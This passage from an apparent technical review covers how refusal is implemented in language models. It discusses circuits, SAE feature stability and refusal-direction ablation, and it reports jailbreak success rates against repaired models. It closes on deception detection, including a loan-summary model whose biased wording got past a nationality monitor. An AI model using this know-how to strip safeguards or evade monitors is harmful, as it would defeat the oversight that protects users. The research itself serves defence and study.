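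Part of the circuit's effect comes from the search, which selected the circuit so that the model would give harmful answers using only the other units. The effect generalises to new prompts, but a circuit chosen without that goal might have had a smaller effect. The paper reports no tests of the damaged models' general ability. A classifier judged around nine in ten of their replies harmful, so most of the text was presumably coherent.

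### Different circuits for the same refusals

When Yu and colleagues repeated the search from scratch on the same version of Llama, the circuits had an average overlap of only 0.26. This is a Jaccard index, the measure of overlap that Frank used to compare lists of heads. If two circuits have n units each and share s of them, then

J = s / (2n − s)

s / n = 2J / (1 + J) = 0.52 / 1.26 = 0.41

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.26 share about 41 per cent of their units. If each had 10,000 units, they would share about 4,130, out of 15,870 distinct units in total. This is far more overlap than chance would produce, since two random selections of 1 per cent of the units would share only about 1 per cent of their members. The shared units could be the core of the refusal mechanism, or they could be units that the model needs to write any fluent sentence, as Yu and colleagues also suggest.

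They take the low overlap as evidence that the model implements refusal redundantly. The removal test gives some reason to doubt this, because removing a single circuit ended nearly all refusals. If the model had several working refusal circuits, the others should still have produced refusals. The circuits may all depend on the shared units, or some of them may work only when the rest of the MLPs are off. A better test would remove only the units that appear in one circuit and not in another. If the model still refused after this, but stopped refusing when the shared units were removed, that would show that refusal depends on the shared units.

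The researchers also followed the circuit during safety training, starting the search at each saved checkpoint from the circuit found at the previous one. The overlap between successive checkpoints fell from 0.98 (about 99 per cent of units shared) at the start to 0.78 (about 88 per cent) after 20 checkpoints. The overlap between the base model's circuit and those found several steps into training was around 0.60 (around 75 per cent).

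These values depend on where each search begins. Starting from the previous circuit favours similar results, which helps explain why the overlap is so much higher than between independent searches. The search might also return a slightly different circuit even if the model had not changed. To measure this, researchers could restart the search from a known circuit on the same checkpoint. If that gave an overlap of 0.80, most of the apparent drift would come from the search.

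Another useful test of robustness would be to remove the base model's circuit from the fully trained model. If the trained model kept refusing, safety training would have built support for refusal outside that circuit. The overlap between the two models' circuits can't show this alone, because a few new units might matter more than thousands of old ones.

### Backups that only appear after damage

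Redundancy is hard to detect by removing one component at a time. Suppose a model refuses when its total refusal signal exceeds 5, and two components each contribute 6. Removing either one leaves 6, so the model still refuses and each component looks unimportant. Removing both leaves 0, and the model no longer refuses.

A backup can also be silent in the intact model. Suppose the second component contributes

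max(0, 6 − contribution of the first)

The second component adds nothing while the first is working and 6 once the first is removed. A researcher who measured only the intact model would leave it out of the circuit. This is an extreme form of self-repair, in which other components make up for a loss. Frank observed a milder form, in which one later head contributed more after the leading refusal head was removed.

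In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for such backups among the SAE features of chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They found evidence of redundant features that stay dormant until earlier features are suppressed. An attribution graph of an ordinary refusal would therefore omit them.

A small 2026 experiment on Llama-3.1-8B shows how easily the idea of redundancy can be misapplied. Removing one refusal direction at every layer made the model answer 97 per cent of harmful requests. Removing each layer's own direction gave the same figure, and skipping the layer that had provided the best single direction gave 98 per cent. The write-up concludes that refusal is redundant across layers and that no single layer is necessary.

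But this experiment tested whether the intervention was necessary at each layer. When the intervention skipped a layer, that layer's contribution to refusal entered the residual stream, where the removal at the next layer could erase it. The result therefore shows that one step of the removal was redundant. To test whether refusal has backups, the experimenter would need to damage one layer, leave the others alone, and check whether the model still refuses.

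Real backups would make refusal more robust to the loss of one component, but not to the loss of something they all depend on. Two refusal heads in different layers may look independent, but if both rely on the same harmfulness signal, losing that signal disables both. Backups also make monitoring harder. If a model can refuse in several ways, a developer who checks one circuit after an update might find it damaged although the model still refuses, or intact although the model no longer uses it.

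### When a refusal changes form

A change in the output does not always mean that a safeguard has failed. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, give the clearest example. (This is a different Liu from the one who studied layer-by-layer detection.) They looked for MLP neurons that control refusal in Qwen3-4B, a chat model with 350,208 of them. For each neuron they calculated

importance = c × Δa

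where c measures how strongly the neuron pushes the output towards words of refusal, and Δa is the change in its activity when the researchers disrupt the sensitive words in a request. If c is 0.5 and the activity falls from 6 to 2, the importance is 0.5 × (−4) = −2. A neuron that reacts strongly but has no effect on those words scores zero. Because c counts only direct effects on the output, the method favours late layers, and the 50 highest-ranked neurons were all in the last fifth of the model.

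Removing these 50 neurons reduced the model's preference for refusal words by 64 per cent on the 16 requests used to find them, and by 57 per cent on 200 new ones. Removing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed the preference by 0.2 per cent.

The researchers then examined the replies to 520 harmful requests. About 80 per cent had changed form, but the researchers classified only three as harmful compliance, and all three included disclaimers. In 296 cases the model replaced its stock refusal with a warning. When asked about making a bomb, for instance, it no longer said it was unable to assist, but it still called bomb-making illegal and dangerous and gave no instructions. A test that counted phrases like "I'm unable to" would have recorded these warnings as lost refusals.

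Liu and colleagues conclude that the 50 neurons control a thin refusal template, and that a more robust tendency to warn about harm lies beneath it. This explanation fits most of the replies, but other results in the paper make the model look less safe. They classified another 96 replies as unclear, and in some of these the model had begun to do what the user asked. When asked for climate denial, for example, it started an article called "The Climate Change Myth". If all the unclear replies counted as compliance, the total would be 99 of 520, or 19 per cent.

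In a separate table, the researchers report that removing the same number of neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals into compliance, judged from the first 60 tokens. That is hard to reconcile with 3 of 520 unless they counted any reply that didn't open with a refusal as compliance, including warnings. In another test on a Qwen model, they removed a broader set of neurons, chosen using more of the reply's opening, and counted compliance on 15 of 16 prompts. We can't tell whether the warnings survived without knowing how they scored these replies.

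They also call the model's factual objections to harmful premises "indestructible" under all the conditions they tested, which mostly involved removing MLP neurons. Arditi and colleagues got unsafe answers from several older Qwen models by removing a single direction, so a safeguard that survives one kind of damage may well fail under another.

Removing the top 50 neurons had much less effect in some other models. It weakened the preference for refusal words by 39 per cent in small Llama and Gemma 3 models and had no effect in Gemma-2-9B. Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences in design, but the search may also have missed the right neurons. In the small Llama model, removing neurons chosen by a gradient-based method weakened the preference by 49 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for the original method in the same test. More extensive damage eliminated all 12 refusals in that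 model but also degraded about half of the replies, so it had clearly affected more than the refusal mechanism.

When the researchers compared the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B, they found weight changes above their detection threshold only in the attention layers, and none in the 50 neurons they had identified. They suggest that chat training trained the attention layers to send safety signals through existing neurons. This is compatible with Weng and colleagues' finding that MLPs push harder towards refusal after chat training, since unchanged neurons can respond differently to a new input. However, many changes below the threshold could also have a combined effect.

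If the suggestion is right, fine-tuning could disconnect these neurons without altering them. A developer who checked only the neurons' weights would then find the circuit intact even though the model had stopped refusing. This might be one reason freezing the safety-critical weights did not protect the Llama models in 2024.

### The same data, trained differently

The way developers train a model to refuse may affect which components it uses. A comparison published in September 2026 covered three ways of training the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. The first method had the model imitate good answers. The second added written reasoning from a stronger model, and the third taught the model to prefer good answers to bad ones. All three used the same 16,000 ordinary and 4,000 safety examples.

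In all three models, imitation and preference training produced similar refusal directions, while training with reasoning produced a more distinct one. In Llama, a single attention head had the largest effect after imitation training, but MLPs dominated after the other two methods. In Qwen, MLPs dominated after all three methods.

The models also differed in their vulnerability to attacks. Llama and Gemma were especially vulnerable to role-play and similar framings after imitation training, and the other two methods reduced this weakness. Qwen resisted those framings after all three methods but remained vulnerable to encoded text.

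The write-up links these weaknesses to the circuits, arguing that refusals concentrated in attention heads are sensitive to wording. Its results fit this only in part. It describes the Gemma circuit after imitation training as evenly spread, yet attributes the model's weakness to concentration in attention heads. It also says in one place that MLPs dominate in Qwen and in another that attention heads do. With only nine trained models and 60 prompts for each type of attack, the link between circuits and weaknesses remains a hypothesis. The reasoning examples also contained extra text, so the training method was not the only difference.

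Still, the study gives developers a reason to repeat their circuit analysis when they change the training method, even if the base model and the examples stay the same.

### Training a model to refuse without its main signal

If refusals depend too heavily on one direction, a developer can train the model to refuse without it. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a model to refuse harmful requests while they suppress its refusal direction. They recompute the direction as training proceeds, so that the model can't move the signal to a slightly different direction and depend on that instead.

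The researchers tested four kinds of jailbreak on Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. On average, successful attacks moved the models' activations away from refusal along this direction. When they reset that part of the activation to its usual level for harmful requests, most of the attacks stopped working. They conclude that the attacks share one mechanism.

The reset is weaker evidence than it appears. Adding the refusal direction also makes models refuse harmless requests, so restoring it could stop an attack that had worked in some other way. He et al. found that some jailbreaks left a refusal head fully active, which is hard to explain if all jailbreaks share one mechanism.

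The training may still help, because a model can learn a second way of recognising harm without seeing every attack in its exact form. The researchers report that it made several kinds of attack less successful on all three models while preserving general abilities such as question answering. It also took much less computation than ordinary adversarial training, which generates new attacks during training. But the method prepares a model to lose only one direction at a time. Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that control refusal, so developers should search the repaired model for new ones and test whether it still refuses harmful requests when those are removed.

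### Strengthening or retraining the circuit

In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) instead strengthen the existing circuit. They identify attention heads that attend to harmful words, as well as MLP neurons and later attention heads whose outputs push the model towards refusal. They then multiply the output weights of these components by a fixed factor, which requires no training.

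Some evidence suggests that the components form a pathway. In five of six models, swapping only the first group's outputs between matched harmful and harmless prompts accounted for 20 to 35 per cent of the difference in the refusal heads' activity in one direction and 39 to 71 per cent in the other. In Llama 3, the figures were only 1 and 18 per cent.

The table gives the percentage of safe replies before and after strengthening, with attacks aimed at the models in three ways.

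| Model | Computer-optimised text | Rewriting by another model | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 77 to 98 | 94 to 96 | 99 to 99 |
| Llama 2 | 53 to 87 | 86 to 94 | 99 to 100 |
| Mistral | 36 to 62 | 2 to 34 | 3 to 70 |
| Guanaco | 10 to 18 | 0 to 6 | 2 to 25 |
| Qwen2.5 | 30 to 70 | 4 to 20 | 4 to 93 |
| Qwen3 | 53 to 89 | 48 to 94 | 82 to 100 |

The gains are large but depend on the attack. The strengthened Qwen2.5 gave safe replies to 93 per cent of the prompts from evolutionary search but only 20 per cent of those rewritten by another model. The results are also better when the attacker does not adapt. The strengthened Guanaco was safe 45 per cent of the time against text optimised for the original model, but only 18 per cent of the time against text optimised for the strengthened version.

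The paper reports an average accuracy loss of 1.7 percentage points across four general tests, but the figures in its table average about 2.0. Qwen2.5 lost nearly 8 points on one test. Five of the six models also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked harmful, with Mistral's refusal rate rising from 32 to 48 per cent.

Stronger interventions sometimes produced fewer safe replies than weaker ones. In Llama 3, strengthening both groups of heads raised the share of safe replies to another type of automated attack from 14 to 89 per cent, but strengthening the neurons as well lowered it to 27 per cent. When Chu and colleagues strengthened the same proportion of heads much more, safe replies to computer-optimised text fell to 8 per cent or less in every model. So the components influence refusal, but the rest of the model can tolerate only a limited increase in their output.

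*SafeEvo* offers a third repair, which restricts safety training to the circuit found in the base model to avoid changing parts that serve other purposes. Over four training runs per model, this left average attack success rates of 5 per cent in Llama, 11 per cent in Qwen and 5 per cent in Mistral. Training the same number of random units left rates of 20, 20 and 13 per cent. Training random units also helped a great deal, but training the circuit worked better.

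The comparison with ordinary safety training is more mixed. When both methods used examples of refusals, Llama answered 17 per cent of harmful prompts after ordinary training and 6 per cent after the restricted version. Qwen answered fewer harmful prompts after ordinary training (1 per cent, against 7 per cent after the restricted version), but it also refused more of the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones (28 per cent, against 7 per cent).

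Some of this restraint reduced safety. The restricted Llama model had learned to refuse obviously harmful requests, but it had not become much better at distinguishing harmful prompts worded to resemble those harmless ones. It still gave harmful answers to 62 per cent of these prompts, compared with 64.5 per cent for the untrained model and 50.5 per cent after ordinary training.

Neither the strengthened models nor the restricted ones were fine-tuned again, so we don't know whether their gains would last. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits might reorganise under such training. A useful test would be to fine-tune the repaired models on ordinary customer data, measure their refusals again, and then remove the original circuit to see whether those refusals still depend on it.

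## Checking that the features are not artefacts of the tool

Researchers studying refusal circuits mostly assume that their features are real. But SAE features come from a separate training process with its own random starting point and settings. If someone reports that a feature for dangerous requests becomes less active under a jailbreak, we should check whether a second SAE, trained in the same way on the same model, contains that feature and shows the same drop. Directions and circuits need similar checks, because an intervention can change a model's output through a mechanism that the model never uses on its own.

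### Would another run find the same features?

SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one MLP of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order and changing only the seed. Each SAE had 32,768 features. They paired the features one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, and counted a feature as shared if both methods chose the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per SAE, 30 per cent were shared.

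If a refusal circuit consists of ten SAE features, and each has a 30 per cent chance of turning up in another run, a second SAE would contain three of them on average. Refusal features may be more or less stable than this, but a researcher with only one SAE can't tell.

Training more SAEs only slowly reduces the share of features without a counterpart. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of an SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. Some of these features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another SAE responded to fragments of words. A convincing label is therefore little evidence that another run would find the same feature.

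The overlap also depends on the settings. Larger dictionaries and allowing more features to be active at once lowered it, while longer training raised it. SAEs trained with the standard penalty on total activity agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features at each token. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) found that different SAE designs recover different concepts, so even perfect agreement between seeds would not show that another design would recover the same concepts.

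Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. Balagansky and colleagues used these SAEs to match features across layers, and Paulo and Belrose think the success of the matching probably depended on the shared seed. If feature 1,042 starts as the same random vector at every layer, its versions at neighbouring layers may end up alike partly for that reason. To rule this out, researchers would have to repeat the matching with SAEs that started from different seeds.

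### Unstable features in a shared subspace

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives a more reassuring account. The researchers trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the seed. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The feature's reappearance rate is that count divided by 95, so a feature with a match in 38 SAEs has a rate of 0.40.

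On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. About 52 per cent of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the rule for counting a feature as reappearing ignores the encoder weights, which makes it easier to meet.

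The researchers then removed features from an SAE's reconstruction and put the result back into the model. Unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, against 0.44 per cent for stable ones, so the team removed four times as many of them. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing the stable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to surface patterns, such as punctuation and parts of words.

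The result is less reassuring for refusal research, because the damage is averaged over ordinary web text. A feature that matters only for one rare kind of harmful request would hardly affect that average.

Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but the unstable features of different SAEs lay in much the same subspace, a region with fewer dimensions than the whole space. For example, in a plane, one SAE might learn three features at angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another might learn three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both sets span the same plane, but every vector in one set is at least 60 degrees from every vector in the other, so no cosine exceeds 0.5 and no features match.

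Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data whose true features they knew. Features confined to a plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, while the others nearly always reappeared. They don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model. But if a harmfulness feature fails to reappear, the researcher should check whether several features of the new SAE together cover its direction.

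A further test used SAEs trained on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Hardly any of the features were stable, yet automatic labelling could still give the features high scores. Checking for stability can therefore reveal artefacts that have plausible labels.

More training doesn't remove the problem, as about 8 per cent of the features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. SAEs with the standard penalty had almost no unstable features, but at similar sparsity they explained 83 per cent of the variance in the activations instead of 89 per cent. The most practical remedy was to pool features from several SAEs, keep those that reappeared most often, and briefly train the resulting dictionary. This produced stable features with no apparent loss in reconstruction.

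### Matching vectors can have different effects

A feature can reappear in a second SAE without doing the same job there. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests this on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. It removes a feature, separately removes its match in the second SAE, and compares the two changes in the model's output, δ and δ′:

error = Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. If removing the match has half the effect of removing the original, in exactly the same direction, the pair just passes.

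The pass rates for matched pairs in three settings were 12, 41 and 70 per cent, while almost no control pairs passed. Among close matches, where the encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7, the rates were 59, 79 and 89 per cent, so about two in five still failed in the worst setting.

If two matched features have the same overall strength, the difference between what they add at that layer is

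layer error = 2 − 2cρ

where c is the cosine of their decoder vectors and ρ the cosine similarity of their activity. With c = 0.95 and ρ = 0.7, the error is 2 − 1.33 = 0.67, far above the limit, even though the vectors almost coincide. The full version of this measure predicted the output test correctly for about 99 per cent of pairs, and it is much cheaper because it needs no later layers. The percentages come from image models and may be quite different for refusal features, but the same test would work on a chat model.

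### Google DeepMind's test of harmful intent

An SAE could be useful even if its features vary between runs. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how useful SAEs are for detecting harmful requests by comparing SAE features with ordinary linear probes in a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model. A request counted as harmful even if a jailbreak got the model to answer it, so the label measured harmfulness rather than refusal.

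The team expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar prompts. If SAE features correspond to meaningful concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

The researchers trained the probes on harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They added several classes of jailbreak to harmful requests. They also created harmless prompts that contained harmful-looking text, for example by asking only how many words a passage contained. The probes had 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples.

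The researchers tested the probes on another 3,850 prompts from a new distribution. They took these from different collections, including one of harmless requests that look toxic, and altered them with jailbreaks and harmless instructions that were not in the probes' training data.

| Detector | Familiar prompts | New distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the residual stream | AUROC of 1.0 | AUROC of 0.999 |
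| Probe on one SAE feature | Could not fit the training set | Below the linear probe |
| Probe on about 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.002 below the linear probe | 0.048 below the linear probe |

The last row suggests that the SAE discards information about harm and that the loss matters mainly on unfamiliar prompts. The figures in that row are for the original Gemma Scope SAEs. Training them further on chat data improved the sparse probes but closed only about half the gap.

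Smith and colleagues concluded that current SAEs do not find the concepts needed for this task, although a linear probe can find a useful direction. They couldn't tell whether the SAEs had missed the right features or whether the model has no simple concept of harmful intent. Several other groups had also reported disappointing results when using SAEs to probe models, steer them or remove knowledge from them. The team therefore gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, without calling SAEs useless, and recommended linear probes as monitors that need little compute.

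SAEs did help clean the data. One of the features that best separated the two training collections responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers removed such differences before training the final probes, so the linear probe also benefited from the SAE-guided cleaning.

The linear probe scored almost perfectly, so the test can't show how such probes fail on harder prompts. In Swain and Dutta's experiments, by contrast, a simple difference in means barely separated refused prompts from harmless ones. Some labels are also debatable. A request to repeat a harmful text in capital letters counted as harmless, and some developers would disagree.

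### What defenders of SAEs replied

Sam Marks, who has used SAE features to remove unwanted associations from a classifier, objected that even with a perfect dictionary, a probe on a few features might not generalise better than a probe on the whole stream. The result would then count against the idea that classifiers should depend on few concepts, not against SAEs in particular. He would consider the test fairer if people could inspect the features and exclude the irrelevant ones.

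Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable when nobody has data that isolates the unwanted mechanism. In his example, a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies relies partly on gender, and a researcher removes the gender features without labelled examples of gender. He concedes that deleting gendered words also works well on this task, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

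One commenter replied to Marks that if SAEs are to be justified by their usefulness, detecting harmful intent is an obvious place to start. The commenter would have accepted a result slightly below the linear probe's, but thought such a clear gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Another commenter thought the test should measure how well an SAE predicts what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt. The model's concept may differ slightly from the one in the researchers' labels, and an SAE might capture the model's version.

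*Position* (2025) argues that the negative results all concern concepts that researchers already know, and that SAEs are more promising for finding unknown ones. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could also do about as well as SAEs at discovering accidental correlations and poor-quality data. In a companion post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they say that promising early results for SAEs kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

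SAEs can still help split a direction into parts, as Yeo and colleagues did with refusal, but those parts are only a hypothesis until interventions support them and another SAE produces similar ones.

### A fragile dictionary or a fragile model?

SAE features can also change when the input barely changes. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced one word of a prompt with a synonym and compared the active features before and after. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, only 66 to 73 per cent of the active features overlapped. When they chose the altered word to cause as much change as possible, they could switch on or off most of the features they targeted.

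The models' own activity was much steadier. After the deliberate changes, the share of positive examples that linear probes on the residual stream missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and by 0 to 2.3 points for harmful prompts. Each probe detects only one concept, so other activity may have changed more, but the models evidently still represented the relevant concept.

Some change in the features is appropriate, because a feature for the word "bomb" should turn off when the word is replaced with "explosive". In the synonym test, the strongest features that Li and colleagues followed all stayed active, so the features that changed were probably weaker ones. The SAE's cutoff may exaggerate the change. If a feature is active only when its input exceeds 2, a drop from 2.1 to 1.9 switches it off even though the residual stream has hardly changed.

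Researchers can tell whether the dictionary or the model has failed by measuring three things on the same prompts: the SAE feature's activation, the projection of the residual stream onto the harmfulness direction, and the refusal rate. Suppose a rewording lowers the feature's activation from 8 to 0. If the projection stays at 6 and the model still refuses 97 of 100 requests, the dictionary has failed but the safeguard still works. If the projection falls from 6 to 1 and refusals fall to 30 of 100, the model itself probably no longer detects the harm.

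Swain and Dutta's work on jailbreaks needs this check. The safety features that became less active under jailbreaks came from transcoders, and Li and colleagues suspect that transcoders are as sensitive as SAEs. Some of the reported drops in activity could therefore be artefacts of the transcoder.

A natural explanation for fragility in the model itself is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. An attacker might exploit the interference between them. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this in small image models. They trained an SAE, calculated each feature's share pᵢ of the total activity, and defined the effective number of features as

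F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one of them accounts for 97 per cent of the activity and the others for 1 per cent each, F is only about 1.2. If overlap made models vulnerable, training them to resist attacks should lower F. This training lowered F on complex tasks or when capacity was limited, but on simple tasks with ample capacity F could rise while the models became more robust. So overlap doesn't necessarily make a model vulnerable, though measuring F relies on an SAE.

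### The subspace-patching illusion

Interventions can create artefacts even when no SAE is used. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes one in interchange tests that swap only an activation's component along one direction.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 2 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, but no later component uses it. The second controls refusal, but it is 0 for all of these requests. A harmful request therefore gives (2, 0), a harmless one gives (0, 0), and nothing at this point in the model passes information about harm on to refusal.

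A researcher now swaps the component along v = (1, 1)/√2 from the harmful run into the harmless one:

new activation = (0, 0) + [(2, 0) · v] v = (1, 1)

The second number has risen from 0 to 1, so the model moves towards refusing. The swap caused this by taking a number that no part of the model reads and using it to activate a route that is normally dormant on these prompts. The result could therefore wrongly suggest that v carries harmfulness to the refusal mechanism.

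To detect this, the researcher splits v into the part that later components read, (0, 1), and the part they ignore, (1, 0), and swaps each separately. In the example, swapping the readable part replaces 0 with 0, and swapping the ignored part changes a number that later components ignore. Neither swap affects refusal, so the original result was an illusion. If harmful requests had produced (2, 1), swapping the readable part alone would have raised b to 1, and the effect would have been genuine.

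Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that even sensible explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They argued that the examples found in real models came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Wu and colleagues are right that a direction can include parts that the next component ignores and still describe how the model works. The control is still useful because an effect that survives it is much easier to believe.

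Directions found by optimisation, such as those of Wollschläger and colleagues, are most at risk of being artefacts, because the search rewards any route to refusal. The difference in means is less at risk. In the example it is (2, 0), with zero for the dormant number.

### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

Researchers often score a circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that it reproduces when they ablate everything else:

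faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (whole model − everything ablated)

Researchers can ablate a component by setting its output to zero, to its average, or to its value on another prompt. Suppose the whole model has a refusal score of 5 and a fully ablated model scores 0 under each method. The circuit might score 1 when the other components are set to zero and 4 when they are set to their averages, because the averages supply background activity that the circuit needs. The same circuit would then be 20 per cent faithful under zero ablation and 80 per cent faithful under average ablation.

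Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that circuits' faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to apparently minor choices in the ablation method. The choice partly determines what the circuit has to do. If the rest of the model is set to zero, the circuit must support fluent text as well as refusal, but if the rest is set to its values on a matched harmless prompt, the circuit only has to supply what makes the harmful prompt different.

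A circuit's faithfulness score can also exceed 100 per cent. Yu and colleagues' isolated circuit made Llama refuse every harmful request in their test, whereas the intact model refused 48 per cent. The circuit behaves differently from the model it is supposed to explain, so it would be odd to call it perfectly faithful. Searches can find several different circuits for the same refusals, so even a score near 100 per cent would not show that the researcher had found the only one.

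### Cammarata's case for single neurons

Researchers usually train SAEs because they believe individual neurons respond to several unrelated things. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay arguing that this belief is mostly mistaken. The Hindustan Times describes his best-known example, a neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of foxes and cats and to the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken it as evidence that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed shapes, since it also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face.

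He attributes most of the remaining mixture to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first detects one thing and then comes to detect related things too. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model, he preliminarily estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the units have one main function and about 7 per cent have two related ones, while 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata's essay at length in his newsletter, thezvi, and considers the work important, but warns that the 1.7 and 90 per cent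 figures are not directly comparable.

Sampling error is a minor concern. With 500 neurons, an estimate of 70 per cent has a 95 per cent interval of about 66 to 74 per cent. The larger concern is who decides that a neuron has one meaning. "Pointed things" covers many objects, and someone determined to find a common theme will often succeed. A stricter test would check whether the description predicts the neuron's activity on new inputs better than another neuron's description does. Researchers could also apply the procedure to a network with random weights, as Gerasimov and colleagues did with SAEs. If it found clear meanings there too, the estimates would be weak evidence of what the trained network had learned.

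Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that such descriptions can guarantee a complete picture. He suggests that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. This is hard to dismiss because there are so many possible combinations. Qwen3-4B, the model in which Liu, Li and Wu found 50 neurons that control stock refusals, has 350,208 neurons, which form about 61 billion pairs.

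If Cammarata is right, some safety claims would be easier to check. A neuron is part of the model, so it doesn't depend on an SAE's seed, dictionary size or reconstruction error. Two teams could examine the same refusal neurons before and after fine-tuning without first matching features between dictionaries. They would still have to test how the neurons work together and what the attention heads send to them.

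Even a small share of unexplained neurons could be a problem. If 2 to 4 per cent of the neurons in Qwen3-4B were not understood, that would be about 7,000 to 14,000 neurons, far more than the 50 that control its stock refusals. A refusal circuit could also fail under a jailbreak even if every neuron in it were understood.

### What to report with a feature claim

A paper that makes a safety claim about a feature should report at least the following:

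- The number of seeds, how many of the resulting SAEs contained the feature, and whether removing it had the same effect each time.
- The result with a smaller and a larger dictionary, since a general harm feature in one may be several specific features in another.
- The performance of a linear probe and a difference in means on the same prompts, including prompts from a new distribution.
- The effect of altering random features that are about as active, and a shuffled-label control for any probe. For a swap along a direction, this should include the readable and ignored parts separately.
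- The ablation method, and the result with at least one other method.
- The number of independent trials, with a confidence interval.

Small samples matter most when a safeguard appears to work perfectly. Suppose a model refuses all 120 harmful requests in a test. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹²⁰. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the upper 95 per cent bound:

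p = 1 − 0.05^(1/120) = 0.025

So the model could still answer about 2.5 per cent of such requests. Lowering that bound to one in a thousand would require about 3,000 trials without a failure. In Frank's test with no heads removed, Phi-4-mini refused all 33 requests, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 8.7 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same population as the requests that matter. If the 120 prompts are 30 requests in four wordings each, and the wordings of a request always succeed or fail together, there are only 30 independent trials and the bound rises to 9.5 per cent. A jailbreak designed after the test may succeed at a far higher rate than any of these figures.

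The same reasoning applies to seeds. If a feature turns up in all five SAEs trained with new seeds, its true chance of reappearing could still be as low as 55 per cent, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05.

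## Following features for the model's own intentions

A researcher can tell which requests are harmful by reading them, but she can't label a model's aims by reading its replies. Suppose a model selling a used car has been told of several defects and tells the customer there are none. The false reply could come from an aim to mislead, from playing the part of a salesman, or from a mistake. Nearly every method used on refusal starts from labelled examples, which are hard to get for a model's own intentions.

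Most of this research is about deception. In the Google DeepMind paper *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. They argue that researchers don't yet have the examples needed to test a detector for it.

### Why nobody has agreed labels

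One difficulty is telling whether a model is misleading people strategically or out of habit. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out misleads its owner, but it may only have learned that whining gets it into the garden. Smith and colleagues find the same ambiguity in a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began describing the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have been concealing its reasons, or it may just have learned to write harshly about some people.

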